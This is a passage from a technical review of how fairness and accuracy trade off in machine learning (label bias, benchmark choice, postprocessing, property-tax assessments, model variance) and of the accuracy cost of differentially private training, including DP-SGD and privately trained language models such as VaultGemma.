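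The claim that fairness and accuracy agree on ideal data may be untestable if nobody can observe that data. This objection applies to the whole line of research. Cooper and Abrams point out that researchers rarely, if ever, have the true labels in the areas where fairness matters most.

But they use the point against researchers who report tradeoffs. If the records encode past discrimination, they argue, an experiment that scores accuracy on them is measuring a tradeoff between fairness and unfairness. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that fairness needs justifying, when one could equally speak of the "cost of accuracy". The uncertainty applies to both sides, since anyone who says that parity makes decisions worse is assuming that the labels are right. How much that matters depends on the label. Loan approvals record a bank's past judgments and may simply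 reflect its prejudice, while a record of who repaid is harder to dismiss.

The claim is also partly testable, because each kind of bias leaves traces in the data. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women, where 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a positive label. All the men with doctorates are positive and all the men with only a bachelor's degree are negative. Random label errors would have left exceptions, so the men's labels must be correct. Two thirds of the women with doctorates are positive, so errors could have hidden at most a third of the qualified women. The true base rate among all the women is therefore at most 41%, so label bias of this kind can't explain the whole difference from the men's 71%.

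The same data do fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified. At each degree level, the women's rate of positive labels is exactly two thirds of the men's, as it would be if the records missed a third of qualified women. Correcting those labels would shrink the gap in base rates from 44 points to 31. Demographic parity would still reduce accuracy, but by less than it does when measured on the recorded labels.

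In a second invented dataset, equal base rates do pass the test, but any shared rate between 33% and 67% fits equally well. The test can reject some hypotheses about bias but can't identify the true one. It also requires exact probabilities, which no real dataset provides, and errors that are unrelated to a person's features.

Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers model past discrimination explicitly and report how their conclusions change with their assumptions. Researchers who measure a tradeoff would then state how much label bias would reverse it. This seems to be the most practical approach when the true labels are unavailable.

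### The choice of dataset and task

Datasets can mislead even when their labels are accurate. As the first section explained, the Adult dataset's $50,000 cutoff understates the accuracy lost to parity. Ding and colleagues found that the same cutoff also makes a standard model more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%). Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so a fairness method developed on this dataset has been tested on an unusual problem.

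Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from newer census surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house. The effect of the same fairness method varied greatly from state to state. Accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall when a model trained in one state was tested in another. A tradeoff measured on one population is therefore poor evidence about the tradeoff in another.

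How a benchmark scores a method can also affect the measured tradeoff. Defrance and colleagues used the task of predicting who has public health insurance to test a method that sets a separate cutoff for each group. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the method reduced the parity gap and kept the unconstrained model's accuracy of about 79%. When they evaluated it on probability scores, which it was not designed to produce, its AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) was about 70%, against 81% for the unconstrained model. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that fairness greatly reduced performance.

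Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, looked for the conflict in four programs that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- Johnson County, Kansas, offers mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The groups were white and non-white people.
- San Jose, California, inspects apartment buildings for serious safety violations but can't visit all 4,500 properties every year. The groups were richer and poorer neighborhoods.
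- El Salvador supports students at risk of dropping out. The study selected 10,000 of about 300,000 in one region, and compared students who were old for their grade with the rest.
- DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, supplied public data for a hypothetical program that would help 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goals. The groups were poorer and richer schools.

Accuracy meant *precision*, the share of people selected who had the problem. Fairness meant equal *recall* across groups (the equal opportunity criterion), where recall is the share of people with the problem whom the program reached. The researchers used data from one period to choose a separate cutoff for each group, then tested the cutoffs on data from a later period.

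Without adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the jail program, and the disparity reached 250% for the students. The separate cutoffs substantially reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. None of the four changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). That doesn't prove there was no loss, particularly with few time periods to compare, but the estimated changes are small, since one point of precision is five people on the jail program's list of 500.

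Rodolfa and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a program can help only a few people, those just above and below the cutoff are nearly all high-risk. If the last white person selected has a 45% chance of being booked into jail and the first Black person left out has a 44% chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of correct selections by 0.01. Closing the gap takes few swaps because the program selects few people.

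They expect a larger conflict when programs reach further down the list and when the features predict much less accurately for one group. In the jail data, however, precision barely changed at any list size they tried. The result also depends on the fairness metric. Equal recall doesn't require equal selection rates, so the base-rate bound doesn't apply, and the study provides little evidence about the effect of demographic parity.

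### More information: the case of property taxes

Adding informative features to a dataset can reduce disparities, though Ding and colleagues found that adding people doesn't necessarily do so. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves the separation between a group's positive and negative cases if and only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their exam example, they add a second test on which qualified members of the disadvantaged group score one point higher on average than unqualified members. Using both tests lowers that group's error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%.

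*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey et al., 2026) examines this on a much larger scale. Most US homeowners pay a tax proportional to the local assessor's estimate of their home's value. The study compares these estimates with sale prices for 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, in 95% of US counties. An assessment system is unfair in the study's sense, or *regressive*, if it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so that owners of cheap homes pay a higher effective tax rate. By one measure, 98% of counties were regressive.

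Sparse data makes property tax assessments both less accurate and less fair. Buyers walk through a house before making an offer, but assessors often know little more than its size, age and construction quality. Suppose two houses look identical in the assessor's files, but one is in poor condition and sells for $100,000, while the other sells for $300,000. The assessor's best guess for both is $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper house's value and 0.67% of the more expensive one's. A feature that distinguishes the houses would correct both estimates and both effective tax rates.

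The researchers first compared counties and found that those with more accurate assessments also had fairer ones. They then built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three property features and one with up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and in 907 of those both improved. In a third test, they started from the assessors' own valuations and added public census data about each neighborhood, such as income and education. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

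These counts leave out most counties because at least one of the changes there was too small to distinguish from chance, so they could miss small tradeoffs. But large changes in accuracy and fairness nearly always went in the same direction, and the pattern held for other measures of both.

An identity explains much of this. Let s be the logarithm of a home's sale price and ŝ the logarithm of its assessed value. One of the study's fairness measures, β, is the slope obtained by regressing ŝ − s on s. It is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. For two models A and B applied to the same homes,

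β_B − β_A = [(Var_B − Var_A) + (Bias_B² − Bias_A²) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)] / (2 Var(s)).

Var is the variance of a model's predictions, Bias is the difference between its average prediction and the average price, and MSE is its mean squared error, all in logarithms. Smith and colleagues print the two bias terms in the opposite order, which doesn't match their derivation, but their conclusions concern models with equal bias, for which the terms cancel. When bias is equal, a more accurate model is also fairer, unless the variance of its predictions has fallen by more than its mean squared error. New features usually increase the variance, because the model no longer gives different houses the same value.

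Accuracy and fairness are even more closely linked in a regression that makes the best use of its features. If the features explain a share R² of the variation in log prices, then MSE = (1 − R²) Var(s) and β = −(1 − R²). Raising R² from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the squared error by a third and moves β from −0.3 to −0.2. Both improve together because, on these metrics, both depend on the share of variation the model leaves unexplained. The study's main metrics are different and its models are imperfect, so accuracy and fairness are less closely linked there.

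By the same algebra, a conflict remains when the features are fixed. With R² = 0.8, an assessor could make β zero by moving every prediction 25% further from the average, but this would also raise the squared error by 25%. The study therefore shows that adding information allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't rule out a tradeoff between them once the information is fixed. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that tradeoffs may be more common for assessors who already work near the limit of what their data allow. Few probably do, since only 16% of offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models.

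Making assessments more accurate can also make a property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an overvaluation, so appeals make assessments more accurate on average, but they mostly benefit owners of expensive homes.

Label bias is possible here too, because discrimination can lower the sale prices used as the true values. Smith and colleagues cite a study finding that appraisals made at the time of sale were up to 23% lower for homes in majority-Black neighborhoods than for comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that bringing assessments closer to sale prices would still make the tax fairer, because owners in those neighborhoods pay too much even relative to the depressed prices. A low label also reduces the homeowner's tax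 bill, unlike in hiring or lending, where it hurts the applicant's chances of getting the job or loan.

Cooper and Abrams object to collecting more data as a general remedy. Researchers often propose gathering extra features only for the disadvantaged group, which places the burden of fairness on the people it should help. In the US, that group may already be under heavier surveillance. Dutta and colleagues reply that job and loan applicants often want the chance to provide more information, and that an institution can collect it from everyone. The objection is weaker against the property-tax reform, which uses neighborhood statistics that the Census Bureau already publishes.

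## Accuracy and fairness: unequal baselines and random variation

Two research teams can use the same data, labels and fairness metric and still report different drops in accuracy when they make a model fairer. One team may have started with a better model, stopped further from exact parity, or used a random seed that happened to give better results. These differences change the measured tradeoff curve, even though they have nothing to do with how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

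Since 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on postprocessing, which sets a separate cutoff for each group on a trained model's scores. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested these claims and found two errors that had distorted earlier comparisons.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

One error is to compare methods at different degrees of parity. Researchers usually apply postprocessing so that error rates match exactly, while most rival methods leave a gap, and even a small gap makes the problem much easier. The college in the earlier examples had to get at least 14.6% of its decisions wrong under exact error-rate parity, but the minimum falls to 12.3% if it tolerates a five-point difference in true and false positive rates. A rival method with a five-point gap and 13% wrong decisions would seem to beat postprocessing with no gap,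 but postprocessing with the same five-point gap would make fewer errors.

Popular software lacked this relaxed version because it is harder to compute. Exact parity requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates, so the software only has to find one pair of rates. If the rates may differ by up to r, it must find a pair for each group, with no two groups more than r apart on either rate. Cruz and Hardt express this as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. Solving this one usually takes seconds.

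The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. Suppose a new fairness method reaches 82% accuracy with a five-point gap, while postprocessing an older model to the same gap gives 80%. Cruz and Hardt would take the new model's scores and choose the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this *unprocessing* because it roughly reverses postprocessing. If the unprocessed model reaches 85% and the older model reached only 83% before postprocessing, the new model had better scores. The new method should therefore be compared with postprocessing applied to those same scores. If that also gives 82% at a five-point gap, the new method is no better than postprocessing at trading accuracy for fairness.

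Their experiment covered 20 kinds of model. Four were standard types, such as neural networks and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees). The other 16 paired these types with five fairness methods, which either alter the data before training or change the training itself. For each prediction task, Cruz and Hardt did the following:

1. They trained 1,000 models on 60% of the data, using 50 random choices of training settings for each kind.
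2. They unprocessed all 1,000 on a separate 20% of the data and picked the single most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same 20%, they found the best group cutoffs for that model's scores at each permitted gap, in steps of one point.
4. They scored the original 1,000 models and the postprocessed versions of the chosen model on the last 20%.

Cruz and Hardt took five tasks from the census data of Ding and colleagues and ran each one twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. A medical survey brought the total to 11 tasks, 6 datasets and 11,000 models. In every task, setting cutoffs on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

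In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Extra computing may partly explain this advantage, since one of these methods takes 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. The fairness constraint does not explain it, because unprocessing had removed that constraint.

Much of the apparent variation in how much accuracy was lost to fairness therefore came from differences in model quality. On the census income task, fairness-trained and ordinary models occupied separate regions of the plot until unprocessing moved them into the same one. But with four racial groups, the most accurate income model had an error-rate gap of 38 points, and closing it reduced accuracy even with the best cutoffs. With only white and Black people in the data, the gap was 16 points. On two other tasks with these two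 groups, it was below one point without any intervention, so there was almost no tradeoff.

### When group cutoffs fall short

Theory gives a reason to expect this result. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proved that if a model's probability estimates are nearly optimal, postprocessing them is a nearly optimal way to reach error-rate parity. Gradient boosting on large tables probably produces estimates close enough to optimal for this to apply.

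Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases where postprocessing fails badly. In one version, half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and one other feature matches it for 90%, with errors unrelated to group. The most accurate yes-or-no rule ignores the feature, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Because these decisions are identical within each group, postprocessing can equalize error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which gets half of all decisions wrong. A rule that used only the feature would also equalize error rates, but would get only 10% wrong.

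Postprocessing fails here because the first step discarded the probabilities. A good probability model would give members of the favored group a 99% or 68% chance of a positive outcome, depending on the feature, and members of the other group a 32% or 1% chance. Cutoffs of 80% for the favored group and 20% for the other would then reproduce the rule that predicts from the feature alone. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that probabilities don't help if the model is too restricted. A model limited to one input will use group membership, and no cutoff can recover the information in the feature it left out.

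Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models, but they tested only tabular data and error-rate parity. They warn that models trained on small datasets may be further from the best probabilities, and their intervals were wide on the medical survey, the smallest dataset. Postprocessing also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law may forbid.

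Cutoffs can also fail when they are fitted on too little data or on the model's training data. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard software package to eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education. The demographic parity gap started above 20 points in 14 combinations of model and dataset. The cutoffs reduced disparity in nine and failed in five. Each failure reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on data not used to train the model. Cruz and Hardt had already taken the second precaution. Where the gap started below five points, the cutoffs made it worse in three cases out of four, so there is little reason to use them on a model already close to parity.

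### Training settings

Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for each kind of model, but many benchmarks use only one. An earlier benchmark compared seven fairness methods at a single setting and ranked HSIC first. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the comparison in *Different Horses for Different Courses* with several learning rates, batch sizes and network designs. On the Adult data, two other methods did as well as HSIC or better under some settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the leading methods failed to train properly, and two that had looked mediocre did well. With each method at its best settings, several were competitive on almost every dataset.

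The earlier ranking was thus partly an artifact of the settings. Ganesh and colleagues still saw a clear tradeoff between accuracy and demographic parity on Adult and COMPAS, where base rates differ considerably between groups, but no apparent tradeoff on many other datasets.

Image models show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, which took over 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Most of the specialized fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The optimizer (the algorithm that updates the network's weights), its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights had the largest effects on accuracy and fairness. The best optimizer also varied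 between datasets, so a benchmark that uses the same one for all methods will favor the methods that suit it.

Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed for fairness. It raised average performance on all seven datasets and did not lower the worse-off group's performance on any of them. I would not call this a consistent gain in parity, because the better-off group improved more on five of the seven, which widened the performance gap between groups.

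Methods that directly penalize group disparities still lost accuracy after better tuning, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the metric and the method. In a task of predicting whether a celebrity in a photo had wavy hair, one method raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 out of 100 but lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%. Another raised the error-rate parity score from 82 to 94 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

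### Random variation between models

Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions for the same person. On the Adult data, Ganesh and colleagues found that this happened to 17% of people under ordinary training and to between 28% and 47% under the seven fairness methods.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that this instability undermines much of the evidence on unfairness. They trained 100 logistic regression models on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but only half predicted that a second would, so the second defendant's prediction would depend on which model a court used.

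They measure this with *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training process, trained on different samples, agree about a person. If B models make B₀ negative and B₁ positive predictions, the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and is about 0.5 when they split evenly. It doesn't depend on the recorded outcome, so label bias in the test data can't distort it. However, a process can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. With random forests (another method based on many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss.

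Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to train 101 models, take a majority vote, and decline to predict when self-consistency is below a chosen level. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of many models. This makes the voters more stable, so the system abstains less often. The differences between groups' error rates, in percentage points, were:

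| Data and error rate | Average of single models | Vote with abstention | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, false positives, white and non-white defendants | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic and other applicants | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

They report similarly small gaps on all but two of their tasks, one of which is Adult. They conclude that most of the unfairness measured on these benchmarks disappears once researchers account for variance.

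Abstention can't be the main reason, because two of the three gaps in the table were already small in the first column. That column compares the groups' error rates averaged over many models. If one model is ten points worse for white defendants and the next is ten points worse for everyone else, the average gap is zero. A researcher who tested only a few models could report a large gap in either direction, and a fairness method could then appear to fix it by luck. If an institution deploys a single model, that model's gap is still real for the people it affects. Voting helps by giving the institution one system whose gap is reliably close to the average.

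The accuracy gains call for more caution. On Adult, the first version got 8% of its predictions wrong, compared with 17% for the average single model, but it declined to predict the hardest cases, where the error rate was close to 40%. Someone still has to decide those cases. With random forests on COMPAS, nearly half of all defendants would fall below the 0.75 level.

Cooper and colleagues also suggest that impossibility theorems about fairness are beside the point because they concern single models. But Chouldechova's identity holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, including those made by a vote, so voting can't resolve the conflict between predictive parity and error-rate parity. Averaging doesn't remove demographic parity gaps that come from base rates either. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 38-point gap Cruz and Hardt found in census data on 1.6 million people.

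Averaging predictions can even widen a gap between groups. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, compared single neural networks with groups of ten whose predictions they averaged. In judging from a photo whether someone was 40 or older, averaging raised accuracy and widened the demographic parity gap between men and women, each by 2.2 points. Averaging helps most where the networks disagree, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. The effect was much weaker or absent in several other tasks, including all those with chest X-rays. Using a separate cutoff for each group reduced the disparities while keeping the gain in accuracy, which is some evidence that Cruz and Hardt's conclusion extends to images.

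*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same problem in a newer kind of system, language models adapted to recognize speech. On most of the group comparisons, changing the random seed altered the fairness metrics more than changing the model's input compression by a factor of 2.7 did. More varied training data reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The usual validation checks detected seeds with unstable overall performance but not those with unstable fairness.

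### Intervals around a tradeoff curve

Chance also affects which people end up in the test data. Taufiq and colleagues put a confidence interval around the curve that shows the smallest fairness gap any neural network of a given design can achieve at each level of accuracy. To avoid training dozens of networks, they train one that takes the weight on fairness as an extra input, then vary that weight after training to trace a whole curve.

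The upper edge of the interval comes from this network's performance. Suppose that, at one weight, it has 85% accuracy and a 10-point gap on 10,000 people who were not in the training data. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy is above 83.6% with 97.5% confidence. If a similar calculation shows with the same confidence that its true gap is below 13 points, then with 95% confidence a gap of 13 points or less is achievable at 83.6% accuracy, because this network achieves it. This holds even if the network is poorly trained, but the upper edge will then be higher than necessary.

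The lower edge is harder to establish than the upper, because a better network might exist. Taufiq and colleagues lower it by an estimate of how far their network falls short of the best. To get this estimate, they train a few more networks in the usual way, typically two, and take the largest margin by which any of them beats the curve. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the shortfall tends to zero as the training data grows. With limited data, though, two extra networks can't rule out a much better one.

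They then ran six published fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, a set of celebrity photos and a set of online comments, using three fairness metrics. A result below the interval is "unlikely", because it seems too good to be achievable. One inside it is "permissible", and one above it is "suboptimal", because a fairer model with the same accuracy very probably exists. The shares below come from these new runs, not from scores in the original papers:

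| Method | Unlikely | Permissible | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3% | 51% | 45% |
| Postprocessing (RTO) | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Fairness penalty, "logsig" version | 0% | 66% | 33% |
| Reductions | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| Fairness penalty, linear version | 1% | 85% | 14% |
| Kernel density method | 0% | 97% | 3% |

On a simple average of the six methods, about a quarter of the results were suboptimal, meaning they overstated the conflict by more than sampling error can explain. Almost all the others were permissible, but not necessarily optimal, since a result inside the interval may still be a few points from the best.

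The weak results for postprocessing may still be consistent with Cruz and Hardt's findings. RTO is a different algorithm from theirs, and Taufiq and colleagues did not use unprocessing to put all the methods on the same underlying scores, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the quality of the base models.

The curves varied greatly between datasets. A near-zero gap was much easier to reach on the online comments than on COMPAS. The smallest achievable demographic parity gap rose sharply on the celebrity photos once accuracy passed 90%, but gradually on Adult and COMPAS. Taufiq and colleagues therefore argue against applying one fairness threshold, such as a maximum gap of 10 points, to every dataset.

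## Accuracy and privacy: the cost of noise and the tests that hide it

Differentially private training adds random noise, which makes learning harder, so private models are usually less accurate. The drop in accuracy depends on the data, the computing power and the tuning, and better tuning has removed a good part of the drop that researchers used to measure.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Each step draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction that would most reduce the network's error on that example. The step then moves the parameters along the average of these gradients. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, so it may leave a trace in the finished model that an attacker can detect.

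DP-SGD shortens the long gradients and hides the rest under noise. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, write the step as

w′ = w − η [ (1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) ξ ].

Here w and w′ are the parameters before and after the step, η is the step size, B is the number of examples in the batch, and gᵢ is the gradient of example i. The clip function shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The last term adds independent, normally distributed noise, ξ, to each parameter, and σ sets the size of the noise.

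Suppose a network has two parameters and C is 1. An example with gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing any example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1. If σ is also 1, the noise on each parameter is typically about as large as one example's entire contribution, so an observer can't tell with confidence whether the example was included.

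Each step still leaks a little information, and training takes thousands of steps. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total leakage from σ, the number of steps T, and the share of the dataset in each batch. The resulting guarantee adds a second parameter, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines differential privacy, to allow for rare outputs that break the limit set by ε.

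δ should be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of examples, because a program that published one random record in full could satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/N. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then calculate how much noise they need to add.

### Why large batches and large datasets help

For a network with p parameters, the noise in one step is about σC√p/B long, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C. With a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise is about four times that maximum for a batch of 250 and a quarter of it for a batch of 4,000.

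Larger batches use each example more often, however, so the same guarantee eventually requires a larger σ. The arithmetic is simplest when every step uses the whole dataset. T steps with noise σ then leak exactly as much as one step with noise σ/√T. A single step needs σ of about 0.65 to reach ε = 8 with δ at one in a million, so 2,500 steps need about 33. For the network with a million parameters, the noise compares with the longest possible signal as follows:

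| Training examples | Noise ÷ signal at ε = 8 | Noise ÷ signal at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| 500,000 | 0.065 | 0.42 |

Ten times as much data reduces the noise tenfold at the same level of privacy. Training can succeed even when a single step contains more noise than signal, because the noise partly cancels out over many steps while a consistent signal adds up.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of thumb that larger batches stop helping beyond a size of roughly N√(ε/T). With ε = 8 and T = 2,500 steps, that is about 2,800 for a dataset of N = 50,000 and 28,000 for one of 500,000. In the paper's calculations, raising ε, the amount of data or the batch size alone soon does little to reduce the noise, but raising the batch size together with either of the other two keeps reducing it.

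### How the measured loss fell

Before De and colleagues' paper, the best private result on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 without extra data was 71.7% accuracy, at ε = 7.5. They reached 81.4% at ε = 8, a nearly identical guarantee. To find out which changes mattered, they added them one at a time and measured accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training:

| Training setup at ε = 8 | Accuracy |
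|---|---|
| 40-layer network without normalization | 50.8% |
| + Normalization within each image | 66.3% |
| + Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| + Standardized weights | 71.2% |
| + 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| + Averaging the parameters over time | 79.7% |

Image networks normally rescale their internal signals using statistics from the whole batch. This mixes information between examples and breaks the privacy calculation, so private training can't use this method. Rescaling within each image restored most of the benefit. The altered copies are crops and mirror images. Treating each copy as a separate example would use more of the privacy budget, so De and colleagues averaged the gradients of all copies of an image before clipping, which leaves the image's maximum influence unchanged. Averaging the parameters uses no additional privacy budget because the privacy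 calculation already assumes that the attacker sees the model at every step.

Still larger batches and 32 copies per image brought accuracy to the final 81.4%. Another team soon combined these techniques with one of its own and reached 82.5%. About ten points of the earlier loss had therefore been an artifact of weak optimization. Several researchers had also concluded that large networks suit private training badly, because the noise grows with the number of parameters. That common belief was an artifact of weak optimization too. In De and colleagues' tests, the 40-layer network beat a 16-layer one at every ε from 2 upward.

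The private network was still about 14 points less accurate than its ordinary version, which exceeds 95%. At ε = 1, the best of the new networks reached 56.8%, less than the 60.3% of an older method that used handcrafted features. De and colleagues didn't count the privacy lost by trying many training settings on the same data, so a strict accounting would give a somewhat larger ε.

On ImageNet, a harder benchmark with 1,000 classes, they reached 32.4% at ε = 8. The previous best was 6.9%, with a weaker guarantee. They then tried *pretraining*, starting with a network that had already learned from four billion labeled images in an internal Google collection, without any privacy protection, and using DP-SGD only to adapt it to ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 86.7% at ε = 8 and was still 83.8% at ε = 0.5. The same pretrained network reached 88.5% when adapted without privacy, so even the very strong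 guarantee lowered accuracy by less than five points.

### The objection to public pretraining

That guarantee covers the ImageNet photos but not the four billion images used for pretraining. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have questioned whether such a model should count as private. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) cites their work and makes the same argument about language models. A model may memorize someone's personal details during pretraining, and private adaptation afterwards doesn't erase them. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can search them for as long as they like. Calling the model "private" may give people a false sense of security. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web data without the explicit consent of the people in it.

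The objection has less force when the two datasets differ in sensitivity. A hospital that adapts a public model to its patients' records gives those patients a real privacy guarantee, whatever the model learned from the web. But the ImageNet result, a loss of less than five points, reflects the effect of protecting only the second dataset. When all the training data needed protection, the best accuracy was 32.4%.

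Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that overlap between the pretraining data and the private data invalidates the privacy guarantee and inflates a private method's scores. ImageNet mostly shows everyday objects and animals, which any huge photo collection will also contain, so results on it may be a poor guide to results on medical scans or other data that looks unlike the web.

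### Language models trained privately from the start

McKenna and colleagues studied what it takes to protect all of a language model's training data. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise, then fitted a formula that predicts performance from model size, training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. In their setup, each person contributes one piece of text.

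Private training calls for a smaller model, larger batches and more steps than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. For 10²² arithmetic operations, the usual rules recommend a model with about 10 billion parameters, while the best private model has about 100 million. Developers who follow the usual rules get very poor private models, and part of the accuracy loss they measure is an artifact of that choice. In one comparison, a well-chosen setup matched the best of three standard setups with a fifth of the computation.

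More computing alone doesn't solve the problem. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, performance stopped improving at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. Improving it further would take data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well at ε = 10 would take data from about a billion people. These figures come from small models and batches of 1,024, and the researchers calculated the effect of larger batches but did not test it.

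VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, used this approach. It has a billion parameters and was then the largest openly available language model trained with privacy protection from the start. A refined version of the formula predicted its final training loss to within 1%. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of text, and σ was 0.61. By the calculation above, the noise was about 4% as long as the longest possible signal. With the same σ and batches of 1,024 sequences, the noise would have been 19 times as long as the longest possible signal.

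The guarantee is strong, with ε = 2, but the model lags well behind ordinary ones:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Its gap to Gemma 3 isn't purely due to privacy, because it uses Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

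In return, the model showed no detectable memorization. When given the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model did so for some passages. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and for seven copies together the standard bound weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages gets little formal protection.

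The trivia scores suggest that private models have particular trouble with facts. To test this, Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone, then used an automatic grader to check each claim against the real article. On articles about AI, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 49% for a Gemma 2 model with the same training data but twice the parameters. On science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data predated the articles. The grader often disagreed with human judges, but in a separate comparison of private and ordinary fine-tuning, humans also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

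That comparison also showed that *perplexity*, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, can hide a drop in correct claims. The team adapted a six-billion-parameter model to about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On science topics, the version with ε = 16 often had better perplexity but made fewer correct claims.

A further experiment tested whether a small model could learn invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The test had only five facts at each frequency. It also varied only the noise, so better tuning might lower the threshold. But some difficulty with rare facts is unavoidable, because a private model must behave almost the same whether or not any one example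 was in the data.

### What no training method can remove

Differential privacy forces some minimum error even in a simple count. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 1,000 patients who have a disease, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If ten patients' records change so that the true share moves by one percentage point, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7.

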